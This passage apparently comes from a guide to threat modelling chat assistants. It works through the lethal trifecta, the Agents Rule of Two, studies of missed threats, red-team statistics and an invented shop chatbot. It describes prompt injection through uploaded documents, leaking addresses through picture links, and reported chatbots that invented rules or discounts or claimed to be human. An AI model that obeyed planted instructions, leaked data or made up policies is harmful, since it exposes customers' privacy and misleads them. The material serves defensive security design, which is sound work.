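A capability that is safe on its own may become dangerous when the team adds another. The email assistant from earlier can leak a user's messages to a stranger only if it has access to private data, reads text that the stranger can influence, and has some way to send information out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Because the team can't rule out injection inside the model, the practical response is to remove one of the three capabilities.

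| What the team removes | What remains possible for the email assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It summarises a single newsletter and can send the summary on | It cannot search her mailbox |
| Outsiders' text | It works only with notes she wrote herself | It cannot read incoming mail |
| Ways to send information out | It summarises all her mail on her screen | It cannot send mail, edit shared documents or load pictures from the web |

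The last row is probably the least painful for most users, but it is also the easiest to get wrong, because information can leave in ways people may not think of as sending, such as in a web address that contains private text.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, also from 2025, makes this a general rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties unless a person supervises it or there is some other reliable check. Meta's third property also covers changes to data, so it includes issuing a refund as well as sending a message. A team can easily apply the rule to a diagram before writing any code.

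An assistant with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one that reads strangers' reviews and can issue refunds might pay a stranger without seeing any private data. A memory feature can also carry a hostile instruction from a session with one pair of properties into a session with a different pair. A team that uses the rule should therefore apply it to everything the assistant remembers, and still limit each tool separately.

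The privilege rule that David C favours is stricter. It lets a shop assistant that has retrieved a customer review do only what the reviewer could do. The assistant could no longer look up another customer's order or request a refund for them. The surrounding software would have to track whose text was in the context window and switch off tools accordingly. It should restore the assistant's privileges only when it starts a new context that contains neither the review nor any summary the model wrote after reading it.

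If followed literally, the rule would make some products, such as the email assistant, nearly useless. The shop could follow it more easily because it rarely needs reviews and orders in the same conversation. It could answer product questions from reviews with no tools connected, and handle refunds in a separate context that contains only the customer's messages, her orders and staff-written policies. A customer who asks about both would notice a short delay or a change of tone. The reviewer could still mislead her about a coat, and the shop would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

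## Did we do a good enough job? Checking the analysis and the system

The fourth question involves checking both whether the analysis found the threats that matter and whether the finished system behaves as the analysis assumed. If the shop's team lists every serious threat to its assistant but makes a mistake in the code that should reject refunds above fifty dollars, the product is unsafe even though the analysis is good. Another team might test that code thoroughly but never consider that a wrong answer could make a customer miss a deadline.

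Shostack says the question began as a largely mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats, and later also covered whether the team had filed tickets and fixed the problems. These checks take minutes, but a team that found five threats out of fifty could pass them all. He also suggests asking the people involved whether they would threat model again and recommend it to colleagues. Their answers help a manager judge whether the practice will last but are a poor guide to what the analysis missed.

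### How much people miss

Measuring what an analysis missed requires a list of the threats it should have found. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, made such a list for a system that publishes digital newspapers. Over three years, they observed 57 master's students in computer science analysing the system with STRIDE. The main results come from the first two years, when 41 students worked in ten teams.

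Each team had about 50 pages of documentation, three lectures, a four-hour lab session and roughly ten days to finish at home. The team drew a data flow diagram, applied the STRIDE chart and used a catalogue of twelve threat trees to identify concrete threats in each category. Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then marked the reports independently. They disagreed about fewer than 4 per cent of the threats.

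The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 0.81. Average recall, the share of existing threats that a team found, was only 0.36. It falls to 0.29 without one team, which had the smallest diagram and found 53 threats while missing two.

Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the time a team spent and the number of correct threats it identified. The students considered the method fairly easy, and their answers suggested that they did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them. This makes the fourth question harder to answer, because the teams with the weakest analyses may well have been the most satisfied with them.

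In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31, so the earlier results were probably not limited to an unprotected system.

Professionals might do better than students, especially on a system they know well, but these students had more training in threat modelling than most practitioners at Microsoft had at the time. The experts' scoring is a bigger reason for caution. They gave every threat the same weight, so we cannot tell from a recall of 0.36 whether a team missed the dangerous threats or the trivial ones. They also accepted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue. That does little harm for a publishing system, but in an analysis of a chat system it would penalise a team for noticing a threat missing from the catalogue.

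In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared a technique that considers risk from the start with one that leaves it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats, while the others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A simple count of threats could have hidden this difference. However, the study found no difference in how productively the two groups found high-priority threats, so the extra time spent by the risk-first group may explain much of the result.

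A threat model with many gaps can still improve a design. In the third year of the student study, the teams wrote security requirements before and after they applied STRIDE. Beforehand, they assumed that the system would somehow check who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and a way for customers to check that they had reached the genuine site. Only four teams took part, and some of the improvement may have come from knowing the system better the second time.

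### Checking a finished list

In practice, a team has no list of the threats it should have found. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that threat analysis has no agreed "definition-of-done" and no guarantee of completeness. Practitioners therefore go back over the same material to convince themselves they have not overlooked anything important.

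A reviewer has to remove false threats and notice missing real ones. Experiments have mostly studied how reviewers remove false threats, because a researcher can plant them. One of Mbaka and Tuma's false threats is that a stranger could submit code to a GitHub repository. It sounds plausible, but the repository's owner can set rules that prevent it.

Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students in two countries to judge a list that mixed real and fabricated threats. When students already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which the parts of a system send messages, adding a data flow diagram had no significant effect on their judgements. Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), however, found in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* that 24 participants' answers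 to questions about an application's security were 41 per cent more correct when they had a data flow diagram.

The two results are compatible if a reviewer needs one diagram of the system but gains little from a second. Neither experiment shows that a diagram helps people notice what a list leaves out. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong entries because there is nothing on the page to disagree with.

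A team can estimate how many threats it has missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two groups analyse the shop's assistant separately. One finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's threats, so perhaps its 15 are half of all the threats, which would make 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are still missing. The estimate is too low if both groups overlook the same things, as two groups trained on the same six STRIDE categories probably will.

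A threat model can also be checked against a system's known flaws. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used applications deliberately built with security flaws for people to practise on. One is a banking application with 63 known flaws, ten of them in its AI customer support. They gave diagrams and descriptions of the application to two tools, and an expert judged which flaws the resulting threats covered.

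Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is built around STRIDE, covered 35 of the 63 flaws and none of the ten in the AI support. Adamov and colleagues also tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model and several threat catalogues, including OWASP's list for language models and ATLAS. ThreMoLIA covered 46 flaws from the data flow diagram alone. With extra project documents and the merged results of two configurations, it covered 58, including all ten AI flaws. The fairest comparison is probably between 46 and 35, because Microsoft's tool did not get the extra documents.

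The score does not penalise a tool for listing threats that match no flaw, so a tool that printed every threat in every catalogue would score very highly. The training data for the language model, GPT-5, may also have included information about the applications, although the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce this risk. Even so, missing all ten flaws in the AI support is a fairly clear sign that a tool built for ordinary software will not find this kind of threat without help.

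### Three methods at a small firm

Methods designed for generative AI ought to do better. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues tested three of them on a system that a real company had built. They searched the research literature, found eight suitable papers among 337 candidates, and chose the three methods from those. AIaaS sorts assets into groups and lists STRIDE threats for each. ADMIn starts from attacks on a system's data sets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI is the drawing tool by von der Assen and colleagues that adds symbols for AI assets.

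The company's system reads customers' emails, including PDF attachments, and produces market reports tailored to each customer. The system diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. According to the description, three processes use language models, but the researchers analysed four: reading attachments, processing validated emails, preparing customer records and writing reports. They applied each method to these processes and the data flows in and out of them, then compared the threats with OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language models. One of the list's ten categories, weaknesses in the index used for retrieval, did not apply.

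| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
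| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, the best of the three methods, found the same four of the nine categories, and the third method added none. The fish-counting estimate can fail in a case like this. Because the two methods found identical categories, it would put the total at four and imply that the analysis is complete, even though five categories were missed.

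The missing categories matter to this company. Its supply chain is a concern because it rents its language models from a cloud provider. Its product is a written report, and a customer who bases a decision on a false market figure may well blame the company. Three of the missing categories (improper output handling, excessive agency and misinformation) concern what happens after the model produces output. The methods covered the model's inputs better, perhaps because they borrow heavily from older research on attacks against machine learning.

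The share of actual danger that the methods missed may differ from five out of nine. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues left out doubtful matches between threats and categories, so another pair of researchers might have counted one or two more categories as found. On the other hand, they counted a category as found if a method raised it anywhere, even vaguely. They also studied only one system, and because OWASP's list has gaps, they could not count threats missing from both the method and the list.

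The easiest remedy is to read the OWASP list after using any of these methods. Readers will then at least consider all ten risks, though they must still work out where each could occur in their own system.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the effort needed for regular use. The team considered prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable threats. One member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said that the team on its own would not have caught data leaking through cloud services. To fit the methods into their work, the members wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their task-tracking system.

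These people had read a report about the methods but had not used them, so their ratings of effort are guesses about work that the researchers did. All three methods got their lowest scores for threats that involve people as well as technology, which agrees with the table. But the report included the comparison with OWASP's list, so the ratings don't independently confirm that comparison. The survey is better evidence of what would persuade a small company to try threat modelling than of which method works.

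### Testing what the analysis assumed

Even a complete threat model rests on assumptions about how the finished system will behave, and a team can test most of them. In red-teaming, the best-known kind of test, people or programs that imitate them attack the running system as a real attacker might. The team can also run automated tests that send the system a fixed set of messages and check what it does.

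| Assumption about the shop's assistant | Test | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| The refund code rejects anything above $50 | Send requests for $50.00, $50.01 and a negative amount straight to the code | The limit works for those amounts, and will go on working until someone changes the code |
| Instructions in reviews do not affect refunds | Plant hostile reviews in many different wordings | The failure rate for attacks like these is below some limit |
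| The assistant gives the right returns deadline | Ask real customers' questions and compare the answers with the policy | The error rate for such questions is probably within some range |
| Employees refuse bad refund requests | Slip some into the queue | Employees catch roughly this share of them |

The first test bypasses the model because a red team that attacks only through the chat window may never get the model to request an excessive refund, which would leave the limit untested. The result would look reassuring, but the team would not know whether the refund code had stopped the attacks or the model had happened not to request an excessive refund.

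The other tests need the whole system, with the shop's own system prompt, documents and filters, so a supplier's test results cannot replace them.

A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attacks may mean only that the team lacked time or imagination. The red team should therefore record what it tried, how often, and against which versions of the model and the system prompt. It should also define what counts as a successful attack before it starts, or its members may later disagree about whether an assistant that quoted half of its system prompt had failed.

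A ticked category can also be misleading. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tested whether defences still blocked attacks after the attacks were reworded. The share blocked differed between attack templates, even within the same OWASP category. Most of the targets were simple stand-ins that echo their input, so the results may not carry over to a full chat system. But if wording matters even for targets that always give the same response to the same text, a team should not record "prompt injection: passed" after trying two or three examples.

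### What the numbers can support

In the STRIDE-AI trial, 15 per cent of attacks still succeeded after the researchers had improved their chatbot. That figure understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 15 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.85^10, or about 20 per cent. The attacker therefore has about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

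Now suppose the shop's team improves the assistant further, runs 300 independent attacks, and sees none succeed. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^300. The team can look for the value of p that would make a clean run so unlikely, say 5 per cent, that it is prepared to rule out anything higher:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

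If an attack never succeeds in 300 trials, the team can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To claim a success rate below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 trials without a success, and for one in 10,000 it would need about 30,000.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 independent trials show no failure |
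|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

An assistant that fails once in every 1,000 attempts would pass this test about three times out of four. If the shop answers 10,000 messages a month, that failure rate means about ten bad replies, which is acceptable if they are clumsy apologies but serious if they leak addresses. For failures that the shop cannot tolerate even once, testing the model will rarely provide enough evidence, so the team needs a limit in ordinary code.

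After fixing the problems it finds, the team also needs new attacks for the final count. Suppose two of the 300 attacks succeed, and the team changes the system prompt until both fail. If all 300 then fail on a rerun, the team knows that the change works on these attacks, but it can no longer treat them as a fair sample of what else might succeed.

### Why the trials are not independent

This arithmetic assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure, but successes can cluster, as they seemed to on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the extreme case, 15 per cent of the prompts always work and the rest never do. Someone who picks a prompt at random and tries it ten times then has a 15 per cent chance of success, not 80 per cent, while anyone who finds a working prompt succeeds every time.

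Real attackers also learn from their failures. If the assistant refuses a request but mentions a rule about refunds, the next attempt can address that rule. An attacker who changes the attack in response to the defence is called adaptive, and a fixed test set doesn't simulate one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attackers have an advantage because the developer has to release a defence first, and they can then study it for as long as it stays in use.

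A fixed test set is still useful for comparing two versions of the same assistant, because both face the same questions. To estimate the danger from attackers, the team should give the red team time to adapt and tell it how the defences work, since a determined outsider may find out anyway. The result depends on the attackers' skill and budget, so an entry such as "two people failed to obtain a refund in three days" is less misleading in a threat model than a percentage.

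Honest customers don't adapt in this way, but their questions are not independent either. If the returns page is out of date, everybody who asks about returns may get the same wrong answer, and after a holiday several hundred people might ask in one week. A 300-question test can hide this dependence if the team writes ten versions of each of 30 questions. In the worst case, all ten versions of a question succeed or fail together, which leaves only 30 independent trials. A test with no failures then puts an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the failure rate, not 1 per cent.

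It helps to spread test questions over many topics before adding more wordings of each one, and to draw them from real conversations where privacy rules allow. Test writers tend to produce short, tidy questions about one thing, whereas a customer may write four paragraphs about a ruined birthday and mention the order number halfway through.

### When to redo the analysis

Test results and threat lists both go out of date. Shostack quotes the security engineer Izar Tarandach's approach, "Threat model every story", where a story is a small piece of planned work. A team that does this rarely needs to start over. For a chat system, though, suppliers or outsiders make some of the important changes, so those changes don't appear in the team's planned work.

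| What has changed | What to reconsider | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a new version | Every assumption about what the model refuses, obeys or knows | Everything that depends on the model's replies, with some new attacks |
| The assistant has a new tool | The worst an attacker could do with it, alone or with the existing tools | The tool's limits, both directly and through the chat |
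| The assistant reads a new source of text | Who can write there, and which tools are available when the model reads it | Planted instructions, and the accuracy of answers that use the source |
| Something has gone wrong, here or at a similar company | Whether the threat model contained it | The incident itself, and close variations on it |

A new model version is the easiest change to overlook. If the supplier allows it, the shop can stay on a named version until it has tested the next one. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the shop can run a small fixed set of questions every week and look for a jump in errors. Chance could easily explain a small rise, such as from 4 wrong answers out of 200 one week to 9 the next, so the shop should ask more questions before blaming the supplier.

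New tools and sources require more thought because either can complete a dangerous combination, such as the lethal trifecta, even if it is easy to add. The system prompt also belongs on the list. People edit it casually, and a sentence meant to make the assistant friendlier may also make it more likely to make promises.

After an incident, the team should look up the threat in its records before it fixes anything. If the records list the threat and a defence, the defence failed, and the team needs to find out why its tests did not show this. If the team had accepted the risk, it can now replace its guess about likelihood or harm with an actual case. If the threat is absent, the analysis failed, and the team should look for related threats as well as adding this one. A shop that never considered that its system might give a wrong returns deadline has probably not considered wrong delivery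 dates, prices or warranty terms either.

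## A worked threat model of a customer-support chatbot

Two publications from 2024 answer the four questions for applications built on language models, in very different amounts of detail. *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) applies them to LLM-Doctor, an assistant for doctors that Tete built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes what a team should produce under each question and takes its example threats from a healthcare application.

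| Question | Tete's answer | What AWS asks for |
|---|---|---|
| What are we working on? | A language-model application for natural language processing | A data flow diagram from request to response, assumptions, design decisions with reasons, and the business context |
| What can go wrong? | The six STRIDE categories | Threat statements in a fixed form, with attack steps for the most serious |
| What are we going to do about it? | One or two standard controls for each category, such as multi-factor login against spoofing | Numbered defences linked to threats, ideally one that prevents each threat and one that detects it |
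| Did we do a good enough job? | Continuous threat modelling, security testing and feedback | Automated tests, a scope for penetration tests, a document that the team keeps up to date, and a review of the process |

Tete's first answer doesn't mention doctors or patients and would fit almost any product that uses a language model. Nagaraja and Bahsi later criticised his framework for not linking threats to specific components. This gap is clearest for prompt injection, which Tete puts under tampering. He proposes input validation and integrity checks, but an engineer couldn't tell from this which inputs to check, or where.

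Tete ranked the six categories with DREAD, which rates a threat by damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Aalto University's *Software Security and Large Language Models* mentions complaints that the method is somewhat subjective. He rated only the first three factors, and only denial of service is "high" on all three. It therefore ranks above the disclosure of sensitive information, which is odd for a medical assistant. His most useful advice, given earlier in the paper, is to treat the model as a user whose output the application must validate before acting on it.

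AWS's version gives a team more to work from. Each threat statement names a source, what it needs, what it does, the result and the affected assets. In one example, someone with access to a public application injects a prompt that overwrites the system prompt, and the application returns other patients' data. A threat's source could equally be an outdated help page, but both of the guide's example statements begin with an attacker, and a team that copied them might list only attackers. The guide also recommends testing defences but doesn't suggest how good a result has to be.

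### What the shop is working on

The shop in this example is invented, as are its figures and test results. The shop sells clothes and household goods online. Its assistant answers questions, looks up orders, reads documents that customers upload, remembers past chats and can issue refunds of up to $50. Another company supplies and hosts the language model.

| Kind | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
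| External entities | Customer, support employee, courier, payment company |
| Processes | Chat server, document reader, prompt builder, language model, order lookup, refund code |
| Data stores | Help pages, order records, uploaded files, memory notes, conversation log |
| Data flows | Messages and files from the customer to the chat server, and replies back; files to the document reader; text from every source to the prompt builder, and the finished prompt to the model; requests from the model to the order lookup and refund code, and results back; notes from the model to memory; refunds to the payment company; tracking updates from the courier; chats to the log, and from there to employees |
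| Trust boundaries | Between the customer and the shop; between the shop and the supplier's model; between the shop and its courier and payment company; between one customer's data and another's |

The boundary between customers is easy to leave off the diagram, because the data stores hold all customers' records together and no arrow visibly crosses it. The team draws the language model as a process, even though the supplier runs it, so that all six STRIDE threat categories apply to it.

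The team also labels each arrow into the prompt builder with who wrote the text. Staff write the help pages, but when a customer uploads a courier's letter, anyone could have written it. Order records include the courier's delivery notes, which are easy to overlook. A memory note gets the labels of everything the model read in the chat where the note was written.

The team writes down five assumptions and what would follow if each were false.

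| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The login identifies the customer, and the chat server, not the model, supplies the account number | The assistant may show one customer another's orders |
| Staff update the help pages on the day a policy changes | Everyone who asks gets the old rule |
| The courier's record is right about whether a parcel arrived | Refunds go to the wrong people |
| The supplier does not change the model version without the shop's agreement | Old test results may no longer apply |
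| An employee can take over a chat within ten minutes between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. | A customer who needs a person waits |

Threat Composer, AWS's free tool for recording threat models, can link assumptions to threats and defences, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms. If an assumption fails, a team can use those links to find what depends on it. A spreadsheet would be enough for five assumptions.

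Finally, the team writes a page on what the assistant should say. It may explain the refund policy but not make exceptions, and it must offer to connect anyone who seems to be in danger with a person. It must also say that it is not human. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses to disclose this if it might affect customers' decisions. The team adds this disclosure rule after reading Asianet Newsable's *AI Chatbot Pretends To Be Human*, about an American Express customer who complained that a chatbot called David had claimed to be a person.

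### Ten things that can go wrong

| Threat | What happens | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Changed chat number | Someone alters the conversation number in a web request and reads another customer's chat | Chat server |
| Wrong order | The model requests an order that belongs to somebody else, and the reply reveals the buyer's address | Order lookup |
| Harmful file | An uploaded file exploits a flaw in the software that reads it and runs an attacker's code | Document reader |
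| Planted instruction | A customer uploads a fake courier's letter that tells the model to refund her | Prompt builder, refund code |
| Leaking picture | A stranger's document makes the model put the customer's address in a picture link, and her browser sends it to the stranger's server | Prompt builder, chat server |
| Persuasion | A customer argues until the model refunds orders that arrived safely | Language model, refund code |
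| Mistaken refund | A customer reports one missing item, and the model refunds the whole order | Language model, refund code |
| Shared account | The assistant tells a man about the birthday present his wife asked about last week | Memory notes |
| Wrong answer about refunds | The assistant promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow, or denies one that the law requires | Language model, help pages |
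| Distress | A customer writes that she can't go on, and the assistant replies only about her parcel | Language model, handover to an employee |

The team uses STRIDE to find the changed chat number and the harmful file, and OWASP's list to find the two hostile documents. It finds the wrong answers and the case of the distressed customer by comparing possible replies with its page on what the assistant should say.

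The hostile documents probably have different authors. Refunds go back to the card that paid, so a stranger gains nothing by planting a refund instruction, and the customer is the likely culprit. In the picture-link attack, the customer is the victim. In AWS's form, the threat might read, "A stranger who can get a customer to upload a document can hide an instruction in it that makes the assistant reveal her address, which harms her privacy and perhaps her safety." Naming the source and the victim shows the team that checking customers' honesty would help with only one of these documents.

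The changed chat number resembles a flaw that Pen Test Partners, a security firm, found in the support chatbot of Eurostar, the train company. The system didn't properly verify conversation and message numbers. The firm found three other flaws, and CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* traces all four to familiar weaknesses of websites and the interfaces behind them. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* explains that another flaw was that the system properly checked only the most recent message in a conversation, so the guardrails looked stricter than they were.

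TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Eurostar has fixed the flaws and says customer data was never at risk. A critical blog post, *eurostar chatbot analysis*, objects that the findings show no access to other people's data and no concrete harm, and that severity depends on what the model is allowed to access and do. By that standard, an unverified conversation number would be much more serious at the shop, where chats contain addresses and order details.

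### Ranking the threats and changing the design

The team ranks threats mainly by their worst plausible outcome. Distress comes first because a customer might die. Leaks of another customer's order or chat come second, since an address could reach a violent former partner and the shop can't undo the leak. Wrong answers about refunds come third. Each usually costs the shop about $15, but the shop expects several a week.

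The three threats that end in an undeserved refund (planted instructions, persuasion and mistaken refunds) initially rank fourth, because the shop loses only money. The team first plans to let the model keep deciding who gets a refund, within the $50 limit, and to add a filter for uploaded documents and a firmer system prompt. Then a developer points out that the limit applies to each refund, so a customer with twenty old orders could ask twenty times and collect $1,000.

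AWS suggests that a control which appears against many threats may deserve priority. When the team looks for one, it notices that all three refund threats exist because the model judges who deserves a refund. The team replaces that judgement with a fixed rule. The assistant can now only display a refund button. If the customer presses it, the refund code pays automatically when all of these are true:

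- the order belongs to the account that is logged in;
- the courier's record says that the parcel is lost;
- the shop has not already refunded any of the order;
- the total in the order record is $50 or less.

All other requests go to an employee, who sees the order and tracking records instead of the model's summary. Uploaded letters and arguments can no longer affect whether the code issues a refund or how large it is. This removes all three threats to automatic refunds, so the team no longer needs the document filter to protect those refunds. The developers also find the rule easier to write than the filter.

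The team could have reached this conclusion sooner. AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* advises teams to first decide how much autonomy to give the model, and then where the software should check permissions. The shop had specified a "refund tool" at the start without asking who would decide whether to grant a refund.

Nagaraja and Bahsi recalculate the attack paths in their healthcare study after adding defences. The shop uses a rougher method, rereading its list, and finds a new problem. A rule that covers only lost parcels could turn away a customer with a faulty kettle who is legally entitled to a refund. The CMA specifically tells businesses to take such rights into account when an AI agent handles refunds. The team therefore decides that the code may approve a refund or pass the request to an employee, but may never refuse one.

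| Rank | Threat | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distress | Mitigate: a second model reads the last twenty messages before each reply, and signs of danger bring up a crisis line and the offer of a person | Customers decide what to write, so the shop can't prevent it |
| 2 | Changed chat number, wrong order | Mitigate: code checks that each record belongs to the logged-in account, and repeated failures alert staff | The check works whatever the model writes |
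| 3 | Wrong answer about refunds | Mitigate: code inserts the exact paragraph from the policy | The model can't alter the paragraph, though it may still add something false |
| 4 | Leaking picture | Eliminate: the chat page loads nothing from outside addresses | Customers have little use for such pictures |
| 5 | Harmful file | Mitigate: the document reader runs on an isolated machine with no network access | This limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet |
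| 6 | Shared account | Eliminate: remove the memory of past chats | Order records already hold most of what the assistant needs |
| 7 | Planted instruction, persuasion, mistaken refund | Eliminate: the fixed refund rule | The model no longer makes the decision |

Removing memory is the most contested decision. Customers will have to explain unresolved problems again, and the assistant will no longer have a record of signs of distress in earlier chats. But the assistant's saved notes could carry a planted instruction into a later chat, and they would include private remarks that the shop has no other reason to keep. The team decides that an employee who takes over a worrying chat should follow it up personally, and records this beside the decision to remove memory.

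The team accepts the risk that a parcel the courier has marked as lost turns up later, leaving the customer with both the goods and the refund. The shop expects 200 automatic refunds a month, averaging $30, and thinks about 3 per cent of the parcels will turn up, a loss of $180 a month. Ringing the courier about every refund would take an employee nearly 17 hours a month, at five minutes a call, and cost about $420. The head of support signs the decision and will reopen it if the loss exceeds $500 in any month.

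The shop also has to decide what to do when the assistant has already promised something wrong. Companies sometimes disown such statements. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did so in April 2025 after its support bot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should hold businesses to their chatbots' promises, even when there is a standard disclaimer, because customers can't tell which promises the business has authorised.

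Honouring every promise would bring back the persuasion threat, since a customer could extract a promise from the assistant and present it to an employee. The team therefore has an employee read the chat first and honour the promise if the assistant made it in answer to an honest question. The team also considers insurance. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Lloyd's of London began offering cover in May 2025 for claims by people harmed by a faulty AI product. The shop would rather pay for its mistakes itself, since they cost $15 each.

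### Tests, pass marks and review triggers

The team sets its pass marks before it runs any tests, so that it won't be tempted to lower them afterwards.

| Threat | Test | Pass mark | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | A crisis counsellor writes 60 conversations with signs of danger, some early and some late, and staff choose 100 ordinary ones | The chat page shows the crisis line in all 60, with at most 5 false alarms in the 100 | A new model version, a change in staff hours, or a missed case in the log |
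| Another customer's order or chat | A tester logs in as one customer and requests 1,000 records that belong to others, directly and through the chat | The system returns none of them | A change to the login, a new tool, or a new kind of stored record |
| Wrong answer about refunds | Two employees compare answers to 200 real questions, 40 of them about faulty goods, with the policy and the law | At most 2 wrong answers, none of which denies a legal right | A new policy or model version, or three complaints in a week |

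The pass mark for leaks is zero because the defence is a check in ordinary code. One leaked record would mean the check has a fault, which a developer can find and fix. Zero failures are harder to interpret for distress, because the failure rate could still be nearly 5 per cent after 60 conversations without a failure. The team therefore also keeps the crisis line in the page's menu, where customers can find it even if the second model detects nothing.

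Two wrong answers in 200 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3 per cent, or 30 in 1,000 conversations. The shop can tolerate that if staff correct the mistakes quickly. An experienced employee will read 50 refund chats a week, in line with the CMA's advice that someone suitable should regularly review what an AI agent tells customers.

On the first run, the assistant passes the tests for leaks and wrong answers but misses 7 of the 60 conversations with signs of danger. In six of the seven, the customer mentions self-harm early, then writes more than twenty messages about delivery dates. The second model reads only the last twenty messages, so the mention of self-harm is no longer in its input when the final reply is due. When the model reads that message earlier in the conversation, it classifies it as too mild to act on, because only later remarks make its meaning clear.

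The team has the second model record any possible sign when it first appears. The chat server keeps these notes until the chat ends and adds them to the second model's input before each reply. This adds a data store to the diagram, so the team goes back to the first question, labels the new arrows and decides who may read the notes. The team then asks the counsellor to write new conversations for the retest.

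### Two failures the team would probably miss

In February 2026, the owner of a small British online shop wrote on Reddit that the shop's chatbot had given a customer an 80 per cent discount. According to *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, an article on the Russian news site Championat, the chatbot had worked well for more than six months and had no discount function. The customer chatted with it for an hour, asked it to show how good it was at maths, and then moved on to percentage discounts on a theoretical order. The chatbot made up a code for 25 per cent off and later raised the offer to 80 per cent.

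The shop's system didn't accept the code, but the customer placed an order for about £8,000 anyway. He paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments, according to Hinojosa. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

The invented shop's team would probably have missed this because it tied every threat to a component, and its diagram has no component for discounts. The threat of wrong answers about refunds is fairly similar, but the 200 test questions are all about refunds, and none follows an hour of arithmetic. The fixed refund rule wouldn't help either, since it controls only payments, and the customer's claim is based on what the chatbot wrote.

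The other failure is that a customer gives up. A man in India wrote on LinkedIn that he had spent 20 minutes trying to get an 820-rupee refund from a support chatbot after receiving the wrong order. He could find no way to reach a person and believed the system "was designed to outlast me". Hindustan Times' *‘AI won’*, which reported the post without verifying it, quotes polite replies from the chatbot such as "I'm on top of it."

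The team's improvement makes this failure more likely. Under the fixed rule, customers with a missing item, or a parcel the courier wrongly marked as delivered, have to wait for an employee, and some will leave before one arrives. Every component has worked and every reply may have been accurate, and the log shows only that the conversation ended. A trigger that counts complaints misses people who leave without complaining, and the shop's refund costs look slightly lower because it hasn't refunded them.

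PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from 1 January, businesses must try to connect Californian customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. The rule should shorten the wait, but it may not help much if a customer closes the page after five minutes. The team would first have to suspect that such customers exist, and could then find them by counting refund chats that end without a refund or a message from an employee.

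## Behaviour that cannot be listed in advance

Now that people have reported the invented discount and the customer who gives up, the shop's team can easily add both to its threat model, but the next failure will probably be something else. Because the product can produce almost any sentence, the answer to "What can go wrong?" will never be complete, and the answers to the next two questions depend on it. Critics can fairly ask what a list of threats is worth for such a product.

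### Four claims in one objection

People who raise this objection often run together four claims, each of which was already partly true of conventional software.

| Claim | In conventional software | In a chat system |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in ordinary language are unlimited | A search box also accepts any text | No code sorts the text into a few known cases |
| The same input can give different outputs | Timing, network faults and random numbers already cause this | The difference can change what the reply means |
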